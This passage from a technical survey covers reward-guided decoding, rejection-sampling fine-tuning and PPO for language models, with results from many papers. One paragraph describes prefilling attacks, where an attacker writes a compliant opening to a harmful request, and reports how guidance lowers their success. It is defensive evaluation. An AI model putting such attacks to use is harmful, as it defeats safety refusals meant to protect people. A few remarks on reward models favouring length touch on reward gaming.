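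A reward model could fit the comparison data perfectly by giving the toy answers their correct scores of 0, 1 and 2, yet still score the prefix u at −5 and add 5 or 7 for the ending. ARGS at beta = 1 would then open with u less than 1% of the time. The model could also score every prefix at 0, and guidance would then have no effect until the last token.

The theorem shows what could happen, but what a real network learns from finished answers may still help it score unfinished ones. Rashid and colleagues tested this by cutting human-written summaries short and asking two people which of each pair looked more promising. The reward model's preferences matched theirs on 80% of complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. The last three figures are no better than chance, but the test used only 40 pairs, about ten for each length.

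Larger experiments have had more encouraging results. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested ARGS on Llama 3.1 8B with a strong reward model of the same size. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 44.1% to 51.4%, close to the 52.5% of Best-of-64. With Llama 3.2 3B and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%, while Best-of-64 raised it to 44.2%. An off-the-shelf reward model can guide decoding, but accuracy on finished answers does not guarantee that it will, so it is worth checking the model on truncated answers first.

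### Scores learned for prefixes

One alternative is to train the scorer on prefixes from preference data. RAD (Reward-Augmented Decoding) trains a network with squared error to predict a full-answer reward model's scores from partial text. PARGS, Rashid and colleagues' method, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss. It cuts the preferred and rejected answers to the same length and assumes the preferred answer's prefix is also better. This is often false for a single pair, since the first few words may be equally good. With enough data, though, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how often answers that start with the first are preferred to answers that start with the second.

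PARGS still doesn't sample from the tilted policy. Rashid and colleagues prove that each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two tilted policies, one over prefixes that include the token and one over prefixes one token shorter. The scores for different prefix lengths need not be consistent with each other, as soft values are. The paper calls this a necessary tradeoff for avoiding the sum over all endings.

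A second source of scores is rollouts, which are complete answers sampled from the base model. Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, finishes many prefixes with the base model, scores the results with an ordinary reward model, and trains a network to predict each prefix's average score. Value Augmented Sampling, by Han and colleagues, predicts the same average but uses temporal-difference learning, which also trains each prediction towards the prediction for the next, longer prefix. Both methods need new rollouts and a newly trained network for each new base model.

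Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to both kinds of score, including their own earlier one. In their example against Controlled Decoding, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the decoder favours the second prefix, although only the first can lead to the best answer. Their replacement, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), scores a prefix by the best reward it can still lead to. Training alternates between the usual loss on complete answers and a penalty that pulls each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions.

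They argue that a value function should not depend on the base model, because the base model is what needs improving. That follows if the aim is the highest reward, however far the result is from the base model. Under the penalised objective, the better prefix in the example is the one with the higher soft value, which depends on beta. The risky prefix has a soft value of 5.3 at beta = 1, where it is the better choice, and 1.7 at beta = 10, where the safe prefix is better. The preferred prefix changes at a beta of about 3.

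| Method | Source of the prefix score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Off-the-shelf reward model | Nothing that training fixes |
| RAD | Preference data and a reward model | The full-answer reward |
| PARGS | Preference pairs cut short | How often answers with this opening win |
| FaRMA | Preference pairs and a rule linking prefixes | Best reachable reward |
| GenARM | A reward model built to score tokens | A reward for each next token |
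| Controlled Decoding | Rollouts from the base model | Plain expected reward |
| Value Augmented Sampling | Rollouts from the base model | Plain expected reward |
| Integrated Value Guidance | A learned value function, with a second score for tokens | Value of each short block |

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two remaining methods in the table. GenARM adds token-level rewards to an unaligned model's predictions. Integrated Value Guidance uses token-level guidance to write candidate blocks and a learned value function to rank them.

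More accurate value estimates lead to better answers. Han and colleagues trained scorers on 32,000, 64,000 and 96,000 examples and measured each one's error against the average reward of ten continuations. As the training set grew, the mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.81 to 0.68, and the reward of the guided answers rose from 0.29 to 0.36 to 0.41.

### Early comparisons on summaries and dialogue

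The two papers by Rashid and colleagues compare these scores most directly. Both used TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, and evaluated 100 summaries per method with a separate full-answer reward model. The 2024 experiment used GPT2-large, which was already old and small, and the 2025 one used Llama 3.2 1B. The two experiments used different reward models for evaluation, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Standard errors range from about 0.14 to 0.33.

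| Method | GPT2-large (2024) | Llama 3.2 1B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 1.46 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | 1.56 |
| FaRMA | not tested | 2.05 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | not tested |
| DPO | 0.81 | 2.08 |
| PPO | 2.41 | 2.05 |

Training on prefixes appears to make a large difference in the 2024 column, where PARGS beats ARGS by 0.79 and comes close to PPO. A year later, the gap between PARGS and ARGS was 0.10, well within the noise. Part of the 2024 gap came from the decoding rule, because ARGS took the top token while PARGS sampled tokens at random. PARGS scored 2.06 with the top-token rule.

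Best-of-10 looks much stronger on the larger models in the 2024 paper. On HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, PARGS with Llama-2-7B scored −0.88 and Best-of-10 scored 0.17. With GPT-4 as judge, PARGS won 36% of its comparisons with Best-of-10, tied 11% and lost 53%. PARGS's lead over ARGS and Controlled Decoding on HH was not statistically significant. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, PARGS with Zephyr-7B scored 0.21 and Best-of-10 scored 1.15.

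Guidance took less computation, though. By the paper's count of arithmetic operations, scoring ten candidates per token added 4.3 times the computation of ordinary generation with GPT2-large and 0.47 times with Llama-2-7B, whereas Best-of-10 always added 9 times. The 0.47 figure depends on a reward model about 20 times smaller than the language model, and PARGS gave clearly worse results in that setting.

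FaRMA mainly improves speed. Its network scores every possible next token at once, so each step takes one call instead of ten. Generating the 100 summaries took 5 minutes, compared with 31 for PARGS and 2 for the unguided model. On HH with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PPO 1.92, a difference within the standard errors. The paper omits Best-of-N on the grounds that CARDS, a method that samples blocks and rejects low-scoring ones, had already beaten Best-of-N elsewhere. CARDS scored 1.92 on HH, but ten of its answers to the same prompt were nearly identical.

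Han and colleagues report a better result for guidance. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred their guided answers to those of Best-of-128 in 49% of comparisons, and guidance used no more than a sixth of the computation. Their scorers were much larger than those in the 2024 paper, which may explain some of the difference. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, subtract a multiple of a harm score from the reward and use the result in several decoding methods. Their results favour Best-of-N, which gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. They note that their way of calibrating the multiplier has an exact justification for methods that score whole answers, but is only a heuristic for token-level guidance.

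### How errors compound

A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of guided choices, and small errors in the score can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes a, b or c with equal probability, where an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. The tilted policy should write a and b equally often. Suppose the scorer is accurate except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, measured on the scale of exp(score/beta). The decoder then writes a 52.4% of the time. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, that means about 524 a's instead of 500, when chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 30. Small errors in individual scores have then made the guided policy quite different from the target.

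A delay does even more damage. In the other example, the scorer is perfect but one token late, so it rates the prefix without the candidate token. All the candidates get the same score, and the decoder reproduces the base model exactly. A similar delay could easily occur in a proof or a program, where a mistake often becomes visible only later.

Zhu and Lu use a consistency rule to bound the effect of inaccurate scores. On the exp(score/beta) scale, a correct prefix score equals the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For the toy prompt, 0.7 × 1.91 + 0.3 × 2.72 = 2.15, which is Z. If ε is the largest relative violation of this rule at any step, then after T steps the probability of any set of answers under the guided policy differs from its probability under the tilted policy by at most 2Tε.

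Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens requires an ε of at most 0.005%, or at most 0.25% if the text is generated in 20 sentence-long blocks. These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary errors partly cancel, but the guarantees are easier to meet with fewer, longer steps. However, because good sentences are rarer than good tokens, longer steps need more candidates.

More computation can compensate for a moderately inaccurate scorer. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many partial answers at once, and after each step it copies those whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen. Zhu and Lu prove that the work grows only polynomially with the number of steps T if the scorer's error ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They also prove that, for any method that relies on base-model samples and prefix scores, the worst-case running time grows at least as fast as (1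 + ε)^(2T/3). For 1,000 steps, that factor is about 2 when ε is 0.1% and about 10^14 when ε is 5%.

### Backtracking

The procedures so far never remove a token. VGB, the algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, can either add a token or delete the last one at each step. With scores again on the exp(score/beta) scale, the weight of each possible next token is its base probability times the score of the extended prefix, and the weight of deleting is the score of the current prefix. Half the time the algorithm does neither, which makes the process converge.

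At the toy prefix u, deletion has weight 1.91, and the two endings have weights of 0.86 and 1.06, which add up to the same value up to rounding. With correct scores, the algorithm therefore backs out of u half the time that it moves. If the scorer rates u at twice its true value, the algorithm enters u too often but backs out two times in three, and these effects cancel over a long run. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scores of finished answers are exact, the finished answers end up following the tilted policy even if the prefix scores are wrong by a constant factor.

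The guarantee requires a number of steps that grows roughly as H³ for an answer of H tokens, though a simple change can cut this to H². Even H² is a million for 1,000 tokens, so the method is more practical with blocks of tokens or short answers. The paper's experiments stop at the first finished answer, which saves time but can bias the result.

Those experiments are small. On strings of 32 brackets, no block-level baseline beat VGB on both accuracy and variety with a similar number of model calls. In a second experiment, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than token-level guidance did, with an error of 70 against 92 and standard errors of about 7 to 8, but it was no better on the distribution of data types. There is a good theoretical case for backtracking, but it hasn't yet been shown to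 help with long answers from a large model.

### A fine-tuned model as the scorer

Rearranging the formula for exact guidance turns it into a way of obtaining scores:

log( tilted(token | prefix) / base(token | prefix) ) = (soft value after the token − soft value before it) / beta

In the toy case, log(0.62/0.70) and 0.65 − 0.77 are both −0.12. Someone who already has a model fine-tuned towards the tilted policy therefore also has a token-level scorer, without further training. Its scores are consistent in Zhu and Lu's sense, because any model's log-ratio to the base model is the exact soft value for some reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that token-level sampling with consistent scores does not amplify errors as the answer gets longer. They suggest this is why earlier researchers found that such scores guide decoding better than separately trained ones.

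Alignment-Aware Decoding, the method of Berdoz and colleagues, is a decoding method that still requires fine-tuning, because it scores tokens by the log-ratio of their probabilities under a DPO-trained model and the same model before DPO. At each step it keeps the tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's, then picks the one with the highest ratio. Without this filter, it would pick tokens that are very unlikely under both models but slightly less unlikely under the DPO model.

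On OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after DPO, the method raised the average reward from 3.27 with ordinary decoding to 3.84. Best-of-2, which uses about the same computation, reached 3.44. A GPT-4 judge preferred the method's answers to ordinary DPO answers 71.5% of the time. In a study with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 40 human raters preferred the method's answers to ordinary DPO answers 58.7% of the time. Best-of-4 matched the method on one dataset with about twice the computation, but on two others even Best-of-50 did not. The method gave mixed results with models trained by PPO.

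The guarantee about consistent scores applies to sampling from the tilted policy, so it doesn't carry over to Alignment-Aware Decoding, which picks the token with the highest ratio. On the toy prompt, with the tilted policy at beta = 1 as the fine-tuned model, v has the higher ratio (1.26 against 0.89), so Alignment-Aware Decoding always returns B, with a reward of 1. Taking the tilted policy's most likely token at each step returns C, with a reward of 2. Berdoz and colleagues report gains large enough to take seriously, but the support for them is empirical.

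### Guidance from gradients

All the methods above choose among continuations that the base model proposes, whereas gradient-guided decoding also uses the reward model to propose tokens. Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO (Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization), finds positions where the base model is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. At each one, it uses the gradient of the reward with respect to the text to estimate how much each possible token would raise the score, and inserts the token with the highest estimate. The base model then continues to the next uncertain position. The algorithm repeats this process a few times for each segment and keeps the highest-scoring version. GGRO needs access to the reward model's internals, but it still doesn't require fine-tuning the language model.

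GGRO's largest gain was in safety. In a prefilling attack, an attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request and lets the model continue. These attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B alone, 34.3% with Best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. Guidance should beat selection here, because after a compliant opening the base model rarely writes a refusal for Best-of-N to select. On MMLU-Pro, GGRO scored 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for Best-of-64. With the 3-billion-parameter model and the weaker reward model, GGRO's advantages over the best alternatives were about a percentage point or less, and on some tests it had none.

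Lin and Zhang also ran GGRO without the gradient, which turns it into block-level Best-of-N. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 54.0% to 52.9%, compared with 44.1% without guidance. The attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%. So on reasoning questions nearly all the benefit came from choosing among segments, and the gradient mattered mostly when the base model's own proposals were bad.

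## Iterative tuning on selected answers

Iterative tuning moves the selection step of Best-of-N sampling into training, so that the model learns to imitate its own best answers.

### The loop

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, introduced the best-known version, whose name stands for Reward rAnked FineTuning. One round has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
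2. Score all the answers.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the rest.
4. Train the model on the kept answers, then start the next round with the updated model.

Step 4 uses the standard next-token loss from supervised fine-tuning, −log policy(token | everything before it), summed over the tokens of the kept answers. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round, 8 to 32 answers per prompt, and two passes over the kept answers.

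Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually means the same loop with a checker in place of the reward model, keeping every answer that passes, though some authors use the two names interchangeably. With a checker, the rule "keep the highest-scoring answer" must also require that the answer passes. Otherwise, when all n answers fail, they tie for the highest score and the model is trained on wrong answers.

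Like Best-of-N sampling, the method needs no value estimator, because it keeps or drops whole answers. The drawback is that training reinforces every token of a kept answer equally, including any detours and lucky guesses.

Three related methods change one part of the loop:

- STaR writes a single answer per problem, always taking the most likely token, and retrains from the original model in each round. For problems it gets wrong, it shows the model the correct result and asks for reasoning that leads there. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, found in preliminary tests that models given this hint often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the correct result anyway.
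- RRHF collects answers from a range of sources, whereas RAFT relies mainly on the model in training.
- RSO uses the accept-or-discard procedure for the tilted policy to choose answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, much as DPO does.

### How rounds compound

Suppose the toy model fits the kept answers perfectly. After one round with n = 4, a single sample from it follows the Best-of-4 distribution. In the second round, each of the four new answers is equivalent to a best of four, so the winner is equivalent to the best of sixteen. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) gives the general rule that m rounds with n answers each are equivalent to Best-of-N with N = n^m.

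| Rounds | Equivalent to | A | B | C | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Answers sampled per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 4 |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 0.000 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.48 | 8 |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 12 |

The number of samples grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the strength of selection grows exponentially. Ten perfect rounds with n = 4 would take 40 samples per prompt and match Best-of-N with N at about a million. Several rounds with a small n are therefore efficient, but they can easily overshoot. By the third round, the toy model's answers have almost no variety left, as the entropy column shows.

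Real training falls far short of this ideal. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness with n = 32. Before training, the model's single answers had an average reward of 0.77, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43, which perfect imitation would have reached in one round. After 10 to 12 rounds, when the reward had stopped rising, single answers averaged 2.29.

One reason is that the model gets only one winning answer per prompt and has to learn from these what makes answers to other prompts good. Another is that the loss heavily penalises giving a kept answer a low probability, but penalises leaving some probability on bad answers much less, so a model that fits imperfectly tends to spread its probability too widely. Sessa and colleagues saw this on a summarisation task, where pure imitation of Best-of-8 raised the reward more slowly than training that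 also penalised answers Best-of-8 would rarely return. Whatever the model fails to learn in one round is also missing at the start of the next.

Compounding works differently with a pass/fail checker. Further rounds help because the model fits the correct answers imperfectly and because a better model starts to solve prompts that it used to fail. If the model fitted all the correct answers perfectly, it would always be right after one round, and further rounds would add nothing.

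### Comparison with reinforcement learning

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the RAFT model earned a reward of 2.29, compared with 2.08 and 2.16 for two PPO models. Human judges preferred RAFT's answers to those of the two PPO models by 66 to 14 and by 44 to 32, with the remaining comparisons tied. However, the comparison was uneven. Because of memory limits, the PPO runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while RAFT trained the whole model.

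Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods more carefully on mathematics in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They drew prompts from a set of about 860,000 problems, sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration, and tuned the settings of every method. The table gives accuracy averaged over three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), with 16 sampled answers per problem.

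| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT came within a point of PPO on both models. RAFT++, an improved version described below, beat PPO on both and came within a point of GRPO. The differences between methods are more informative than the large jump from the untrained model, because some of that jump may reflect formatting. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) rewarded a different Qwen model just for stating a final answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy on sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%.

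RAFT++ borrows two devices from PPO. Xiong and colleagues update the model more than once on each batch, so by the second update it is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each token by

ratio = current probability / probability when sampled

Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. For each token in a kept answer, RAFT++ maximises the smaller of 1 + ε and the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. With ε = 0.2, a token sampled with probability 0.10 stops contributing to updates from this batch once its probability reaches 0.12.

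Importance sampling without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026), a version of GRPO with neither clipping nor the importance sampling ratio slightly outperformed the original in most tests. Both results are consistent with the view that removing clipping does harm only when the ratio is kept.

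Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE, which in their version rewards right answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1. On the LLaMA model, dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong improved training reward the most. Dropping prompts whose answers were all right did little, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts with no correct answer, which rejection sampling with a checker also does.

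The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't confirm it, and one of the paper's results doesn't fit it. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also removes the effect of prompts with only wrong answers, because every answer's reward then equals the average. Yet this change alone did not raise the reward.

### Loss of variety

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to entropy (the average uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities), which fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models. A model with low entropy keeps generating similar solutions, so it rarely produces a new one to learn from.

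Token probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of a token in a kept answer lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including those that lead to equally good answers. The correct solutions the model happened to write become more likely, and it writes them again in the next round. GRPO also penalises wrong answers, which instead spreads the probability they lose across all the alternatives.

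Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two effects by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its correct or only its incorrect answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Training on correct answers improved pass@1, but beyond eight attempts the model did worse than before training. Training on incorrect answers kept the model's entropy close to its original level and improved pass@k across the range of k.

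Correct answers are still needed. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models and found that training on both correct and incorrect answers worked best. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text when trained only on incorrect answers, and learned to guess the result without working through the problem when trained only on correct ones.

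GRPO slows the loss of variety but does not prevent it. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *ReCo* (2026) reports a final entropy of 0.04 for GRPO and 0.16 for a reweighted version. *GRPODropout* (2026) improves on GRPO by leaving out some of the correct answers to which the model already assigns the highest probability. The same idea could be applied to rejection sampling, though the paper doesn't test this.

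A simpler remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more. In Xiong and colleagues' test on the LLaMA model, this stabilised the entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training.

### Hard prompts

Sampling the same number of answers to every prompt fills the training set with easy problems. In one of Chaudhry's experiments, the 34 hard prompts out of 100 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set that had no new answers for 51.1% of the hardest problems it drew on.

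Tong and colleagues' remedy is to keep sampling until each prompt has a set number of correct answers, 40 in one version, with a cap on the attempts. They applied it to a dataset built once with a fixed model. Yao and colleagues adjust the number of samples during training. If a prompt has pass rate p and receives n samples, the noise it adds to the training signal is at most G²/(pn), where G is the typical size of the gradient from a correct answer. For a fixed total number of samples, the noise is smallest when

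n is proportional to G/√p

If two prompts have equal G, one the model solves 4% of the time gets four times as many samples as one it solves 64% of the time. The harder prompt then yields a quarter as many correct answers as the easier one, compared with a sixteenth under equal sampling. A further term reduces n towards zero for prompts the model almost never solves, since some of these are beyond its ability or have a wrong reference answer.

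Applied to RAFT++ on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the rule cut the update steps needed to reach a given accuracy to between a quarter and a half of the original number. This count excludes the preliminary sampling needed to estimate p and G. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 36.4% to 39.6%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 49.1% with and without the rule.

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, object that the preliminary sample fails on the prompts that matter. With a pass rate of 10%, eight attempts produce no correct answer 43% of the time, and the rule then treats the prompt as unsolvable. They instead estimate pass rates from earlier training or keep sampling until enough correct answers appear. Many such prompts can be solved with more attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a problem set on the first attempt and 81.3% within 256 attempts.

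### Challenges from 2026

Two later studies found a much larger gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on up to 100 counting problems. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 answers per problem from the base model in a single round and trained on the correct ones. Chaudhrychose the settings for this method by searching over 27 runs, but used a single published recipe for GRPO.

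GRPO still beat rejection sampling by 8 to 11 percentage points on every set of prompts. On the prompts that the base model sometimes solved, one round of rejection sampling reached 66.9%, no better than the base model's 67.3%, while GRPO reached 77.8%. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. Three rounds of rejection sampling, each with fresh answers, reached 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. That 3.2-point gain over one round is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which a model's score could change on a different machine.

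Chaudhry points out that this doesn't contradict the near-tie that Xiong and colleagues found. Their RAFT sampled from the current model at every iteration and could draw on hundreds of thousands of problems. Chaudhry's version reused old answers to a few problems, with no limit on how many came from easy ones. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 refreshes of the samples, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples. The experiment does not separate these effects.

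Carrino and colleagues trained smaller models on 1,800 grade-school problems with eight answers each. The models' accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, was as follows.

| Model | Before training | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.5 | 14.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9 | 41.8 | 43.0 |

The smallest model collapsed within 20 steps and wrote extremely short answers. Carrino and colleagues blame the lack of negative feedback. The scoring may have contributed. It gave 0.1 points for correct formatting, and RAFT kept the top answer to every prompt, so when all eight answers were wrong, the model would have trained on a correctly formatted wrong answer.

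Together, the experiments suggest that rejection sampling performs nearly as well as GRPO when the model is capable, prompts are plentiful and the samples are fresh. They give little reason to expect similar results from a single round of rejection sampling on a small set of prompts.

### Choosing the settings

With a reward model, n sets the strength of selection, and the benefit of raising it flattens quickly. Dong and colleagues reached a final reward of 2.18 with n = 8, 2.25 with n = 16 and 2.33 with n = 32. With a checker, n mainly determines which prompts contribute. A prompt with a 5% pass rate yields at least one correct answer 19% of the time with n = 4 and 81% of the time with n = 32.

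Keeping one answer per prompt gives every solved prompt equal weight, whereas keeping all the correct ones favours easy prompts. A cap of a few distinct answers per prompt is a reasonable compromise, and Chaudhry suggests it might narrow the gap to GRPO but did not test this. The kept answers should include the token that marks the end of the answer. Chaudhry's first runs did not train on that token, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose to 36%.

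Each round can continue from the latest weights, as in RAFT, or restart from the base model, as in STaR. The choice wouldn't matter if the model fit the kept answers perfectly, because those answers alone determine the target. In practice, continuing preserves what the model learned in earlier rounds, including its mistakes. Restarting limits the accumulated damage, but the model has to relearn everything from the current batch. Continuing is the natural default for many short rounds, while restarting is more attractive for a few rounds with a large set of answers each.

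Dong and colleagues stopped training when the reward had stayed at about the same level for three rounds. With a learned reward model that may be too late, because the score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. A separate judge's scores on unseen prompts are a better guide to when to stop. To limit drift from the base model, Dong and colleagues also propose subtracting beta × log(policy/base) from each answer's reward before ranking. With n = 8, a beta of 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

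Average reward can hide the main failures, so developers need other measurements. Falling entropy, or a pass@k that drops while pass@1 rises, indicates that the model's answers are becoming less varied. The remedies are raising the sampling temperature, running fewer rounds or switching to a method that also learns from wrong answers. Counting the prompts that have never produced a kept answer shows whether hard problems are adding to the training data. If that count stays high, the hard prompts need more samples, or the model needs worked solutions from another source.

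Answer length can drift in either direction during tuning. Using a reward model, Dong and colleagues saw average length grow from 145 to 158 in one run and stay at 146 in another with a higher temperature. Using a checker, Tang and colleagues found that training only on correct answers made the model's answers shorter. If answers grow longer but an independent judge does not rate them higher, this suggests that the reward model favours length. If answers suddenly become much shorter, the model may have stopped reasoning and started guessing. Reading a few dozen of the kept answers will usually show whether it has.

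## PPO with a learned value network

Iterative tuning gives every token of a kept answer the same credit. PPO learns from both good and bad answers, and it uses a critic to estimate how much each token contributed to the result. An accurate critic lets the policy learn from fewer samples, but errors in the critic can push the policy in the wrong direction, which has made training runs collapse on long answers.

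### One training step

PPO normally needs four models in memory at once, which makes it expensive:

- The policy is the language model that training changes.
- The critic predicts future reward from unfinished text, and training changes it too.
- The reward model scores finished answers and stays fixed.
- The reference is a frozen copy of the base model, which the software needs for the KL penalty.

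A checker can replace the reward model, and a run without a KL penalty needs no reference. One step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a score.
3. Each token receives a reward of −beta × log(policy probability / base probability). The last token also receives the score.
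4. The critic predicts, at every position, the sum of the rewards still to come.
5. The software combines rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token.
6. The policy's weights change so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
7. The critic's weights change so that its predictions move closer to the rewards that followed.

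The updated policy generates new answers at the start of the next step. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the critic computes the values for all positions in one pass over the answer.

Step 3 follows the layout in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). The rewards of one answer add up to its score minus beta × log(policy(y)/base(y)). The average of this total over the policy's answers is the usual objective, expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence. On the toy prompt with beta = 1, all three answers have a total of 0.77 under the tilted policy. For C, this is the score of 2, plus 0.12 because u has become less likely than under the base model, minus 1.35 because the ending has become more likely. When all totals are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

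The KL penalty is larger on average for longer answers, because the KL divergence at each token can't be negative. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could keep a model from learning to reason at length.

### The clipped objective

The policy update in step 6 uses the same ratio as RAFT++, a token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. It maximises the average, over the tokens in the batch, of

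min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. For a token with a positive advantage, the incentive to raise it ends at the upper limit, as in RAFT++. With a negative advantage and ε = 0.2, the incentive to lower a token sampled at probability 0.50 ends at 0.40. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If that token has instead risen to 0.70, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the update still pushes the probability back down.

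Clipping has no effect on the first update from a new batch, but PPO, like RAFT++, uses each batch several times. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, made four passes over each batch of 512 answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint.

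Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the base model over the whole run. Neither is a hard limit. Clipping only removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond the clipping boundary, and updates for other tokens can still push it past.

PPO's limit on the probability ratio has a weakness in language models, which, unlike robots, choose from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, therefore use a variant called DPPO, which limits the change in probability itself. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so that any failure to reach nearly full reward would point to the training method. The reward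 rose and then collapsed with PPO's clipping, but it stayed stable with DPPO as long as the advantages did not rely on the critic's later predictions.

### Advantages and GAE lambda

The standard way to compute advantages is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Let V(t) be the critic's prediction just before token t, and r(t) the reward for that token. The one-step change in expectations is

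δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

with V equal to zero once the answer has ended. The advantage adds up this change and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

advantage(t) = δ(t) + lambda × δ(t+1) + lambda² × δ(t+2) + …

At lambda = 0, a token's advantage is the immediate change in the prediction. At lambda = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the total reward that followed minus V(t).

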